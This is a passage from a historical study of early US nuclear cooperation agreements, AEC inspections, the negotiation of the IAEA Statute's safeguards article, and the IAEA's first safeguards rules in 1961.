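The agreement also set no penalty for breaking it. At a June 1964 hearing, published in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), Congressman Craig Hosmer asked what the United States would do if a country violated such an agreement. A. A. Wells, the AEC's director of international affairs, said he needed to reflect for a minute, then answered that the AEC would declare the agreement void and ask for the material back. Hosmer asked what would happen if the country refused. "Then we are in more trouble," said Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman. Ozga explains that officials had regarded enforcement as a moot point because they were dealing with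 friendly countries.

### Six kilograms and the needs of a bomb

The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly 50 were uranium-235. The IAEA later set 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the amount at which it could no longer rule out a bomb. Israel's 6 kilograms of uranium-235 were less than a quarter of that. The uranium was enriched to 20 per cent, so those 6 kilograms were mixed with at least 24 kilograms of other uranium. Israel would have needed an enrichment plant to make the mixture suitable for a bomb.

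The plutonium route was also slow. Another volume of hearings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), reports that the American power reactor Yankee, with a heat output of 600 megawatts, could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about 170 grams per megawatt. At that rate, a one-megawatt research reactor like the one Turkey eventually built would take about 35 years to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. It would probably take longer, because fuel enriched to 20 per cent contains less uranium-238 to turn into plutonium.

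In a paper for the 1965 hearings, the AEC called these early limits "self-implementing" to a degree, because the customer received little worth diverting. That reasoning was sound for a single small reactor supplied on the original terms, but the terms soon changed.

Wells recalled that the AEC quickly found research reactors cheaper to run on uranium enriched to 90 per cent. According to Ozga, the more enriched fuel allowed smaller cores and perhaps halved the cost of each fuel element. The Americans also feared losing customers to Britain, which set no limit on enrichment. In 1958 the United States decided to allow enrichment of up to 90 per cent, with as much as 8 kilograms of uranium-235 in the core of some reactors. Officials argued that the old limit duplicated the protection given by inspection, and that keeping the limit could look like a lack of faith in inspection.

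Fuel at that level was weapon-grade, and four cores of the maximum size would hold more than the IAEA's 25 kilograms. Wells told the committee in 1964 that a typical core held only 3 or 4 kilograms and that the supply carried no real risk. His colleague Myron Kratzer added that several European countries had more than one reactor of this kind and that Japan either had a second or was planning one.

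The AEC also moved from leasing nuclear material to selling it. Leases tied up American money, and officials thought American ownership had some psychological value but was not essential, because safeguards would cover the material either way. By 1964 a country that wanted more than $125,000 worth of material for research normally had to buy it and pay within 60 days.

### Stricter terms for power reactors

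Power reactors were a much bigger problem, because a plant the size of Yankee could make enough plutonium for about 16 Nagasaki bombs in a year. According to Ozga, an AEC task force concluded in December 1955 that the United States had given little or no thought to preventing diversion from power reactors as it competed with the Soviet Union and Britain for customers.

From 1956, the agreements for power reactors contained what the AEC called comprehensive safeguards. The most important clause let the United States send inspectors with access "at all times and to all places and data" needed to account for the material. The AEC could also review a plant's design to make sure inspectors could do their work there. It could require the operator to keep adequate records and approve the arrangements for reprocessing used fuel. American negotiators put almost the same rights into the IAEA Statute.

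The new agreements also extended inspection to the plutonium that a customer made with American fuel or equipment, then to any further material made with that plutonium, and so on. The AEC called this "pursuit". Ozga reports that the first agreements gave the United States little or no control over plutonium made outside the fuel elements it had supplied. For example, a customer could have surrounded the American fuel with its own uranium and kept the plutonium that formed in that uranium.

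Power agreements were both stricter and more generous. Some gave customers classified information, with a secret annex on how to guard it. A customer could also keep the plutonium it made, as long as the use was peaceful and under inspection. At first the United States reserved an option to buy any plutonium a customer did not need, but gave this up because it did not want to store the world's plutonium. It also narrowed its control over reprocessing, so a customer only had to show that safeguards would be adequate.

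In the late 1950s, American inspectors gained broader rights, and customer countries gained more freedom to hold and process dangerous material. Protection now depended more on inspection, which the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had refused to rely on in 1946.

### What the United States supplied

By early 1957, the United States had signed 43 agreements with 41 countries, 35 for research and eight for power. The Netherlands and Switzerland had one of each. The number of countries was 42 by the end of 1959, according to Fischer (2007), but it later fell. At the end of 1974, agreements with 29 countries, the IAEA and Euratom were in effect, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

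The uranium set aside for reactors abroad grew faster than the number of agreements, from 100 kilograms in 1955 to 50,000 by July 1957. The president had approved these amounts as upper limits, but deliveries took much longer. Turkey's reactor did not start until February 1962, nearly seven years after the country signed its agreement.

The United States also helped pay for research reactors. The AEC had proposed an atomic-powered "peace ship" that would tour the world's harbours at a cost of about $30 million, but the Joint Committee refused and instead offered $10 million for small reactors at universities and in capital cities. The AEC made 26 grants of up to $350,000, each meant to cover half the price of a reactor, though Seaborg said the total cost of each project was often many times the American share.

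Twelve of the grants went to countries, mainly in Europe, whose nuclear programmes were well established by 1964. The other 14 went to developing countries. Nine of those reactors were complete by then, as the AEC reported in July 1964:

| Country | Heat output | Started | Use by mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5 megawatts | September 1957 | isotopes, research and a university course |
| Venezuela | 3 megawatts | July 1960 | shut down since September 1961 for lack of trained staff |
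| Taiwan | 1 megawatt | April 1961 | isotopes and teaching |
| Portugal | 1 megawatt | April 1961 | calibration and physics experiments |
| Greece | 1 megawatt | July 1961 | isotopes and physics |
| Turkey | 1 megawatt | February 1962 | isotopes and neutron research |
| South Korea | 100 kilowatts | March 1962 | isotopes and radiation studies |
| Thailand | 1 megawatt | October 1962 | early work on preserving rice bran |
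| South Vietnam | 250 kilowatts | February 1963 | mostly calibration |

The AEC compiled this list after Hosmer, who had visited some of the reactors, told the hearing that they seemed to be "floundering" and that the United States had done almost nothing to follow up its grants. The AEC said most of the reactors were useful but conceded that countries could use them more. Chet Holifield, the committee's vice-chairman, said reactors had become a matter of national prestige. He said the United States found it embarrassing to give them to some countries and refuse others, so a few went to countries without the people to run them.

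Training continued after a reactor arrived, but on a small scale. From late 1962, the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York advised Turkey's reactor centre through letters and visits, and helped it obtain minor equipment. The Argonne laboratory was preparing a similar arrangement with South Korea. Wells put the cost of such help at less than $25,000 a year.

### American inspectors at work

The AEC described its inspections in July 1965, in another paper for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It planned them every six months and used the rules the IAEA had since adopted to decide how often to visit each plant. Those rules took into account the kind of plant, the kind and amount of material, and whether the country could reprocess fuel.

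Before a trip, the inspectors compared the country's reports with the AEC's list of shipments. They paid special attention to claimed losses and noted any that seemed large for the process. About three weeks before the inspection, the American embassy usually told the host government when the inspectors would come and where they wanted to go.

At a reactor, the inspectors went through the records and then counted the fuel. They could check serial numbers on unused fuel elements and measure the gamma rays from a sample of them to estimate the enrichment. In storage pools, they looked for the blue glow that used fuel gives off, called Cherenkov radiation, and, where possible, had a used element raised towards the surface to see whether the radiation there increased. They also asked about the research, to make sure it served no military purpose.

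The fuel inside a running reactor was harder to check. In some pool reactors, inspectors could see and count the elements through the water. In others, they had to rely on indirect signs, such as the power meter, the temperature and flow of the cooling water, and the position of the control rods. They could be more certain only after a plant in the United States, or one under safeguards abroad, reprocessed the used fuel and analysed its contents.

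These methods were adequate for small research reactors, where American inspectors had done most of their work by 1965. Removing much fuel from such a reactor would often stop it running. But with a large reactor, a dishonest government could also put in undeclared uranium and take out the plutonium without touching the American fuel. The AEC acknowledged that a government trying to divert material would presumably keep false records. Yet the inspections it described did not use seals or other physical security measures, and a host with three weeks' notice had time to hide evidence.

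The AEC had an interest in making its inspections look thorough, and a description of its procedures cannot show whether they would catch a government that cheated. The AEC argued that the effectiveness of inspection was ultimately a political question, because a government that thought it would probably be caught would be unlikely to cheat. It also expected that the number of inspectors would have to grow "many fold" as nuclear power spread.

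The United States began transferring inspections to the IAEA in 1963 but continued its own for several years. Ozga counts 52 inspections in five countries in 1969.

Late renewals caused another difficulty, because an unwilling country could have argued that its obligations had ended with the old agreement. Israel and Turkey both cooperated when their renewals ran late. In 1965 the AEC sent Congress its extension of the Israeli agreement too late for the 30-day wait to end before the old agreement expired, so it asked Israel for an assurance that the existing terms would still apply. The following year, Turkey was late to ratify. Its new terms took effect from 9 June 1966 but did not enter into force until 5 July, according to *Atomic energy, cooperation for civil uses*, and Turkey delivered a diplomatic note recognising that the old safeguards and guarantees continued.

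### Why buyers accepted the terms

A country with no nuclear programme had to accept very little under a research agreement. It gave up no existing activity, and in return for annual reports and occasional visits it could get cheap fuel, training and up to half the price of a reactor. Ozga finds that less developed countries had no significant objections to safeguards in their bilateral negotiations.

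The main alternative was the Soviet Union, which did not ask for formal inspection but still kept some control. It required customers to return used fuel, and some of the technicians it sent with its equipment were trained to spot diversion. Customers also complained of long delays, very high prices and unreliable equipment, so Soviet help was often worse value than American help.

India was more reluctant. Fischer writes that India and its supporters distrusted international controls and accepted IAEA safeguards only when they saw that the United States required them in exchange for civilian technology. In a 1963 agreement, the United States offered India a 380-megawatt power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, with a loan of up to $80 million and a commitment to sell it fuel for 25 years. India agreed to buy that fuel from the United States and accepted in principle that the IAEA would later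 take over inspection.

Even so, India won a concession. According to Ozga, the safeguards at Tarapur applied to the fuel but not the equipment. This distinction would become important if India ever replaced American fuel with another supplier's.

### Where the leverage was weak

The United States set the weakest conditions for the countries that least needed its help. Its first agreements with Britain and Canada gave it no right to inspect and did not require them to report quantities of material. Other industrial countries noticed the special treatment and bargained for better terms. Japan, for instance, resisted the principle that inspections should cover each new generation of plutonium. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, accused the United States of letting its customers write their own rules.

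American leverage came mostly from enriched uranium. The AEC liked to export reactors that needed enriched fuel partly because a customer could not secretly run them on uranium from its own mines. Countries with natural-uranium reactors could buy what they needed on easier terms. Norway sold heavy water and Britain sold natural uranium without controls. Britain also did not require safeguards on the natural uranium that would be used in the power reactors it sold to Italy and Japan.

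The AEC warned in 1965 that competition among suppliers over safeguards would be "a major threat to the system". India was already a clear example. Canada had supplied a natural-uranium research reactor there after settling for a promise of peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor without safeguards because it had no rules for heavy water at the time.

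## How did American terms enter the Statute of the IAEA?

American officials chose the first drafters of the IAEA Statute and circulated the text. In early 1956, they proposed detailed safeguards much like those in their own agreements for power reactors. Most of their wording survived the final conference that autumn. India, France and the Soviet Union objected to parts of it and won some changes, the most important on plutonium. A country that joined the IAEA still did not have to accept inspection unless it asked the agency for help or asked to be inspected.

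### The first eight drafters

In the summer of 1954 the Soviet government was still insisting on a ban on nuclear weapons, and the United States decided to go ahead without the Soviets if necessary. On 23 September Dulles told the UN General Assembly that Washington would press for an agency, which he hoped would start work the following year.

According to the State Department, American officials first approached Britain and Canada, their closest partners in atomic matters. The three then agreed to bring in France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. They later added Australia and Portugal, so that the group included every country outside the Soviet bloc that mined substantial amounts of uranium. Fischer, who took part in the negotiations as a South African diplomat, sees this as a sign of how much political importance the Americans still attached to uranium.

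The group had no member from Asia or Latin America. In late 1954 American officials considered adding India and Brazil, and recognised that a broader group would get much more support from other governments. They decided against it, partly because eight countries already seemed a large number for drafting. Many of the countries the agency was most likely to inspect therefore took no part in writing the first draft.

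Britain gave the State Department a first text in December 1954, and the United States soon answered with a revision. Those two countries and Canada then formed an informal drafting committee. They sent a draft to the other five countries in March 1955 and spent several months incorporating their suggestions. Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, wanted to agree on a broad framework quickly and leave the details to the agency. The March draft therefore dealt with inspection only in general terms and did not list it among the agency's functions. On 22 August the State Department sent a revised text to all 84 members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies.

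At first the eight governments drafting the Statute expected others to accept the finished text. The agency would come into existence once eight states had ratified the Statute, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, a condition the drafters could have met by themselves.

### The Soviet Union joins

On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to take part and offered the future agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium would be enriched to less than 20 per cent, too little for a practical bomb.

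Donald Sole, a South African delegate to the later talks, heard that the Soviets had joined only because the Americans threatened to go ahead without them. His account, in the IAEA's 1997 volume of personal reflections, *International Atomic Energy Agency*, is second-hand, but the timing fits, since Washington had told Moscow in April that it was already negotiating with seven other countries. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* finds that the Soviet government hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful uses of nuclear energy around the world, all of which were good reasons to join once the agency was going ahead anyway.

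Soviet ideas about the agency changed quickly. In July the Soviet government wanted the agency to do little more than advise, with suppliers delivering material directly and each recipient responsible for guarding its own. In late August experts from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion. Isidor Rabi, who led the Americans, reported that the Soviets did not deny that effective inspection was possible but showed no enthusiasm for it. On 1 October the Soviet government accepted the eight-nation draft as a basis for negotiation. It now wanted the agency to hold fissile material itself and to employ inspectors, who would show "due observation of sovereign rights". The State Department thought the Geneva talks might have caused the change.

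The Soviet note also proposed a meeting to work on the Statute. To stop Moscow from taking the lead, the United States sent its own invitations later in October, adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to the original eight. That autumn many governments complained in the General Assembly that future members had too little say, so the drafters promised a conference of all future members.

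### The American safeguards proposals

The twelve delegations planned to meet in Washington in January 1956, but India asked for more time and they moved the opening to 27 February. American officials used the delay to rewrite the provisions on inspection. A group from the State Department, the Defense Department and the AEC agreed that the August draft was too vague and too weak. It drew up the minimum safeguards it thought the United States needed before it could supply the agency with fissile material. After consulting the British and Canadian embassies, the Americans gave the other delegations a revised draft showing the changes they might propose.

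According to Fischer, the twelve-nation group based the safeguards article on these proposals, and the American delegate Ronald Spiers did most of the drafting. Fischer also writes that the United States modelled the proposals on its bilateral agreements. The similarity is clearest in the inspectors' right of access, which both set out in almost the same words.

The dates suggest, however, that the AEC developed the two together. Its task force did not warn about power reactors until December 1955. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, describe the safeguards in the newer agreements as substantially identical to those in the Statute. Both men had advised the American negotiators. The agreements they cite appeared in the *Congressional Record* in June 1956, two months after the twelve-nation group finished. The AEC was probably setting one standard for its own customers and the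 agency's. The United States later encouraged the founders of Euratom to use very similar language.

On 18 April all twelve delegations voted for the draft as a whole, although Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union reserved their positions on some provisions.

### Article XII, power by power

Article XII of the Statute sets out the IAEA's safeguards. It applies to an "Agency project", in which the IAEA supplies or arranges nuclear help, and to any other arrangement that the IAEA agrees to inspect at the parties' request. In those cases the IAEA has six main powers:

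- It can examine the designs of reactors and other special equipment. It can withhold approval only if a design would serve a military purpose, fall short of safety standards or prevent effective inspection.
- It can require the country to follow health and safety measures.
- It can require operating records, which let inspectors account for the uranium, thorium and plutonium that a plant uses or makes.
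- It can call for regular reports.
- It can approve the method of reprocessing used fuel and require the country to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency. Bechhoefer and Stein call this one of the points where diversion could most easily take place.
- It can send inspectors, after consulting the country about whom to send. They have access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves the material, equipment or plant under safeguards.

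At the final conference, Switzerland won countries the right to have their own officials accompany the inspectors, provided the officials did not hinder them. The Philippines wanted every team looking for diversion to include a Soviet inspector and two from the other leading atomic powers, but the proposal got no substantial support.

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that the country has broken its obligations, it tells the country to comply at once and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can then cut off the agency's help and ask for its material and equipment back, and the IAEA can suspend a persistent offender from the privileges of membership. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that a country could not delay these steps by starting the Statute's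 procedure for settling disputes.

The IAEA cannot take material back by force, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action by the Council. Baruch had tried to remove the veto from such cases in 1946. Ten years later, the drafters accepted a Soviet proposal that the IAEA refer security questions to the Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Bechhoefer and Stein called the inspectors' rights "truly unprecedented" but noted that these rights caused relatively little controversy at the conference. This was probably because joining the agency did not in itself subject a member to inspection. Ratification required members to do little more than pay their share of the agency's costs.

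### India's formula for the Board

The Board would approve safeguards rules, appoint inspectors and judge whether countries were complying, so many governments wanted a lasting seat on it. The General Conference, where every member had a vote, could send the budget back to the Board but not rewrite it.

The first eight drafters had struggled with the Board's membership. They thought about giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, but their experts could not find a way to compare uranium with, for example, technical help. They also considered permanent seats for the most advanced countries, but all eight wanted one. Their draft provided for a Board of 16, with five seats for the leading suppliers of fissile material and technical help, five for uranium producers and six for elected members.

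In the twelve-nation group India proposed a formula that divided the world into eight regions. It produced a Board of 23:

| Seats | How the formula filled them | Countries that delegates expected to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the most advanced in atomic energy | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | the most advanced in each region that had none of those five | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
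| 2 | other uranium producers, in alternate years | Belgium or Portugal; Czechoslovakia or Poland |
| 1 | a supplier of technical assistance | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in turn |
| 10 | election by the General Conference for two years | any other members, with most seats reserved by region |

The formula named no countries. Nine of the twelve drafters could expect to stay on the Board as long as they led in technology, and the other three would serve every second year.

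In the IAEA volume, Sole says that Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, based the formula on an earlier understanding with the South African delegation. Sole added the words "including the production of source materials" to the test of which countries were most advanced. These materials are chiefly natural uranium and thorium, so the addition let South Africa's mines count in its favour. He thought the Americans regarded South Africa as almost expendable. Although the formula was not an American design, it suited Washington because it gave lasting seats to the main suppliers and kept executive power in the Board.

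The final conference left the formula unchanged. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed a larger share for Africa and the Middle East, but the proposal failed on a vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. The American and Soviet delegates had both asked the conference to keep the compromise. Critics got a promise that members could review the Statute after about five years, but too few members then wanted a review. Although the Board has since grown to 35 members, it still broadly follows the Indian formula.

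### Two thirds to change the draft

The conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956, with 82 states taking part. The United States had sent out the invitations, the draft and the rules of procedure, which the twelve-nation group had written. An amendment needed the support of two thirds of the participating states, or 55 votes, and delegations had only eight working days to propose one. If the twelve sponsors stayed together, they could block any change with 16 allies.

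The invitation list helped Washington too. It covered only members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies, which excluded Communist China, East Germany and North Korea. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India argued unsuccessfully that only the People's Republic could represent China.

The two-thirds rule affected the recorded votes less than one might expect. A Polish proposal to let the General Conference decide the agency's general policy lost by 37 votes to 24, and a Liberian amendment on Board seats lost by 31 to 15. Both would also have failed under a simple majority, as would the tied proposal from Egypt and its partners. About half the amendments that came to a vote succeeded, including one that let the General Conference discuss any matter within the Statute and another that required its approval for the choice of Director General. The rule probably did more to discourage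 amendments before they reached a vote, since delegations withdrew several.

### The dispute over natural uranium and plutonium

Safeguards took up about half the debates in New York. Several developing countries compared them to colonialism, because the countries with nuclear weapons would never need the agency's help and so would escape inspection. India led the opposition and made more specific demands.

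Bhabha wanted the IAEA to account only for the fissile material it supplied. Natural uranium and plutonium made in a reactor would be exempt. He argued that accounting for more than this would be unfair, because countries that could not obtain uranium on their own would have to work under constant inspection, while a country with a weapons programme could use uninspected material for its civilian industry and keep its commercial secrets.

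France also opposed controls on natural uranium. Its delegate, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, argued that controls should not be so strict that countries avoided the agency. India and France both had interests of their own. India planned to use natural uranium in the research reactor that Canada was supplying, and Fischer attributes the French position to resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb.

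Bhabha was right that the burden was unequal, but his remedy would have exempted natural uranium, which Britain had used to produce plutonium for its first bomb. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, refused, and natural uranium stayed under safeguards.

Bhabha also objected, again without success, that inspection would extend to each new generation of material made with the agency's help. A country that accepted help at the start of its programme, as India might, could never be free of inspectors.

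Bhabha fought hardest over plutonium. The twelve-nation draft let the IAEA decide what happened to all the plutonium from an inspected plant, and the agency could require a country to deposit any that it was not allowed to keep. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. He argued that the Board could, for political or economic reasons, withhold fuel from a country that had come to depend on nuclear power. India was willing to keep the plutonium under inspection but wanted it to stay at home.

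The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time. If every country kept what it made, stocks of weapon material would build up around the world. Inspectors could count these stocks but could not prevent a government from seizing them.

By 19 October, when the conference was due to vote on Article XII, the Soviet Union had sided with India. Goldschmidt feared either deadlock or a narrow American victory. He and August Lindt of Switzerland proposed that a country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building. It would deposit the rest with the IAEA and could get it back later for the same uses.

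The American delegation asked for 48 hours and consulted Dulles and Strauss. The Americans, British and Canadians argued about the proposal throughout Sunday 21 October. Canada favoured it and Britain was reluctant, but all three accepted it, and India agreed that night. The next day the conference adopted Article XII with one abstention and no votes against. Goldschmidt was describing his own success, but Bechhoefer and Stein also credit the compromise with removing the last obstacle to unanimous approval of the Statute.

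The Americans made a limited concession. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that countries would still have to deposit most of their plutonium, because few had any use for it. But the IAEA lost the right to decide freely how much a country could keep, and the exception would grow if more countries built reactors that used plutonium as fuel.

### How far safeguards would reach

India had already won a smaller concession in Washington, a clause in Article XII that gives the IAEA its powers only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". This kept the agency from using help with one reactor as a reason to inspect everything else in the country. It also left the Board and each country to decide which powers were needed at a particular plant.

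India wanted to go further and make safeguards depend entirely on what each agreement specified, so that a country could negotiate lighter terms than the Statute's. India argued for this in New York but never proposed an amendment. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the agency could adapt safeguards to a project but could not leave them out.

Bhabha had a more basic objection to the whole system. Any help with nuclear energy, even training, might let a country move its own scientists and material into weapons work. Inspectors could confirm that the agency's uranium remained in a civilian reactor and still miss this shift. He therefore proposed that the IAEA help only countries without weapons programmes. According to Goldschmidt, India stopped pressing this idea in recognition of French help over plutonium.

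The delegates also avoided defining "military purpose". France proposed that the term cover only nuclear explosions and the use of radioactive poisons in war, which would have let the agency supply fuel for a submarine. France withdrew the proposal, leaving the Board to decide such cases.

The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, said that a promise of peaceful use, together with reports, was enough. He argued that anything stricter would violate the sovereignty of the countries receiving help, unless it also applied to suppliers and came with a ban on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union won a small concession in wording. The IAEA's published Statute requires the agency to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States", nearly the same words as the Soviet note of October 1955. But this duty is subject to the rest of the Statute and to each country's agreement with the agency, so it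 does not cancel the inspectors' rights.

The Soviet government eventually accepted Article XII. Bechhoefer and Stein suggest that it may have shared the American interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. It also gave up little by accepting the article, since it was unlikely to ask the IAEA for help.

### Thailand's amendment

The twelve-nation draft let the IAEA apply safeguards to its own projects and to agreements between countries if the parties asked. The second provision gave the United States a way to hand over to the IAEA the inspection of countries it supplied under bilateral agreements. Thailand proposed letting the IAEA also apply safeguards, at a state's request, "to any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy".

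Fischer recalls that more cynical delegates thought the idea naive, because no sensible government would ask for inspectors. A committee working late one night did not bother to provide for recovering the cost. The conference accepted the amendment, which became part of Article III.A.5 and later helped provide the legal basis for inspecting whole countries. Safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) still cite the article.

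Fischer says the United States had "obviously inspired" the amendment, but cites no document or witness. Bechhoefer and Stein credit it to Thailand and report that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all supported it. The Thai delegate, Thanat Khoman, argued that fairness required safeguards to extend to every country in the world, but none of the three powers offered to open its own programme to them. Fischer's claim is plausible because the amendment served the American aim of a single inspection system. Bechhoefer and Stein might have known of an American role but, as American officials or former officials, had reason not to mention it.

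### Five thousand kilograms

On 26 October, at the signing session, Strauss read out a message from Eisenhower. In it, Eisenhower promised that the United States would make 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available to the IAEA, a quarter of the amount it had set aside for friendly countries that February. Until July 1960, it would also match the combined contributions of all other members. It would deliver the material as approved projects needed it, on terms it had yet to negotiate with the agency.

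The offer was about 70 times as large as the Soviet and British offers combined. It also addressed a weakness in the Statute, which would normally make members' first contributions available for only one year. A reactor needs fuel for much longer, and American bilateral agreements generally promised at least five years' supply.

The conference had approved the Statute three days earlier, so the announcement probably did not influence the vote. The expectation of American fuel had mattered throughout, however, since Washington had drafted its safeguards as the minimum condition for its support. The United States also remained the agency's competitor. In November the AEC said it was prepared to supply fuel abroad for more than ten years.

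### What Washington won, conceded and failed to get

The American lead in enriched uranium helps explain why other governments took the American safeguards seriously, but it does not explain every result. Canada and Britain supported strong inspection, India designed the Board, and France and Switzerland saved the vote on Article XII. Bechhoefer's later article, *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), says that the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, gave full credit to other states in his report on the conference. The State Department never published the report, and Bechhoefer suspected that the department did not want to help an American campaign against ratification.

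An even more important reason for the unanimous vote was probably that joining required so little of members. The United States got strong safeguards powers into the Statute, but it still had to persuade countries to place their plants under safeguards.

| Issue | American aim | Result by October 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' access | all relevant places, data and people at any time | won, where a country had accepted safeguards |
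| Natural uranium | keep it under safeguards | won, against India and France |
| Plutonium | let the IAEA decide how much a country could keep | partly conceded; countries could keep enough for research and for existing or unfinished reactors |
| Scope of each inspection | write detailed powers into the Statute | won, but only as far as "relevant to the project or arrangement" |
| Control of the agency | a strong Board on which the main suppliers had seats | won through India's formula, with some added rights for the General Conference |
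| Links with the United Nations | as much independence as possible | partly conceded; the IAEA reports to the General Assembly and takes security questions to the Security Council |
| Other suppliers' exports | the same safeguards on every bilateral deal | not achieved; in July 1956 Moscow put off talks until countries had ratified the Statute |
| Weapon stockpiles | move fissile material into peaceful use | barely begun; contributions were voluntary and nobody had to stop making bombs |

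## Why did the IAEA have so little to inspect at first, and what changed that?

When the IAEA opened in Vienna in October 1957, it had no safeguards rules and nothing to inspect. Most countries that wanted reactors and fuel got them directly from the United States, which carried out its own inspections. In 1958 Washington also agreed to let Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries, inspect itself. The IAEA's inspectors had little work until 1963, when the United States began handing over to them its inspections in other countries. The Soviet Union stopped opposing safeguards that year, which made it easier to extend the rules.

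### The empty fuel bank

Eisenhower's plan for a bank of nuclear material assumed that the material would be scarce. In the 1987 article *Looking back*, Fischer recalls that by 1957 there was a glut, and that competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined. There would therefore have been little demand for the bank's material, even if the bank had been fully stocked.

The three nuclear powers had pledged enriched uranium to the bank, and Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered raw nuclear material. According to Fischer, almost none of this material ever moved to Vienna. The Agency built no storage facility and recruited no guards, although the Statute provided for both.

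A buyer could deal with Washington more quickly than with the IAEA, and at no greater cost. Direct deals also suited the American government, which could choose its partners with congressional oversight, whereas the IAEA would have to serve any member, whatever its alliances. Ozga reports that Harold Vance, a member of the AEC, pointed out that an agency selling on special terms would compete with the United States for contracts. The IAEA also lacked an effective safeguards system, which the United States gave as another reason for dealing directly. But this cannot explain how the practice began, because the United States had been signing bilateral agreements since 1955. Direct deals also deprived the Agency of plants where it could have gained experience.

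A few countries did use the IAEA as a broker. Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought American-made power reactors through it, probably because they did not want to buy openly from a superpower.

The Agency's Board of Governors was meanwhile absorbed in Cold War quarrels. It met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958, and 72 times the following year. Ralph Bunche, who represented the United Nations at some of its meetings, said the Cold War raged more violently there than at the UN. The Board spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. On 27 June 1958 it voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal, supported by the Soviet Union, to postpone setting up a safeguards division. The next month Sterling Cole, the director general, appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's director and only member.

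### Euratom inspects itself

Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union planning to use nuclear power on a large scale. In May and June 1958, American and Euratom officials initialled a programme to build nuclear power stations there with a total electrical capacity of 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963. Euratom, not the United States or the IAEA, would make sure that the American fuel and equipment, and any material made with them, stayed in peaceful use.

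An annex to the agreement set out principles for Euratom's inspections that closely followed Article XII of the IAEA Statute. Euratom also promised to consult the IAEA so that the two systems would be "reasonably compatible". Euratom and the United States agreed to discuss from time to time whether the IAEA might help, but neither promise gave it a right to inspect anything.

Cole had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress and understood what the agreement would mean. On 12 May he sent an angry telegram to Lewis Strauss at the AEC, and six days later telegraphed Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Board, warned the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". At a meeting in Washington on 6 June, Strauss sided with Cole, arguing that Euratom should not have the right to inspect itself, because other regions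 might set up similar bodies to avoid international inspection.

The State Department and Eisenhower overruled them. They wanted to strengthen West European institutions and bind West Germany to its neighbours, above all France. They also hoped that nuclear power would make Western Europe less dependent on imported oil. These political reasons were enough to decide the matter. Fischer adds that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system while the IAEA had none. That probably overstates the difference, because Euratom had existed only since January 1958 and the agreement referred to a system that Euratom was still "establishing".

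The agreement took effect on 12 February 1959 and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also weakened the case for inspection elsewhere. According to Ozga, governments outside Europe thought supporters of safeguards were hypocritical, and South Africa cited the concessions to Euratom when it rejected stricter rules. Fischer believes the most serious consequence was that the Soviet Union lost any prospect of IAEA inspection in West Germany, and with it any reason to help build the system. But Soviet delegates had already argued against strong safeguards in 1956, so the agreement can at most have hardened their position.

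### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

The first material the IAEA had to inspect was three tonnes of natural uranium, which Japan requested from the Agency for a research reactor, JRR-3. Canada in effect donated the metal. The Canadian and Japanese governments hoped that a real case would force the Board to act.

In January 1959 the Agency's staff proposed a draft agreement that relied on general powers and left some details for later. The Board refused, because members wanted to see the limits on inspection first. India thought a simple promise of peaceful use would be enough. France, India and the United Arab Republic (then the union of Egypt and Syria) thought natural uranium needed no safeguards, and South Africa doubted that three tonnes of it justified them. After several days the Board approved safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Members could see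 that arguing like this over every shipment would be hopeless, so the staff began drafting general rules.

### The rules of 1961

The first general rules took almost two years. The staff presented drafts in May 1959, and a committee of experts under Gunnar Randers, the director of Norway's atomic energy institute, combined and simplified them in early 1960. The Board then sent the text to the General Conference, which took note of it by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions. The Board gave final approval on 31 January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition, with lukewarm support from France.

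*The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), an IAEA document known by its number, INFCIRC/26, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, their fuel, and small research facilities. It applied to the plutonium made in such a reactor, but not to further material made with that plutonium. The rules bound a country only once it had signed an agreement that included them.

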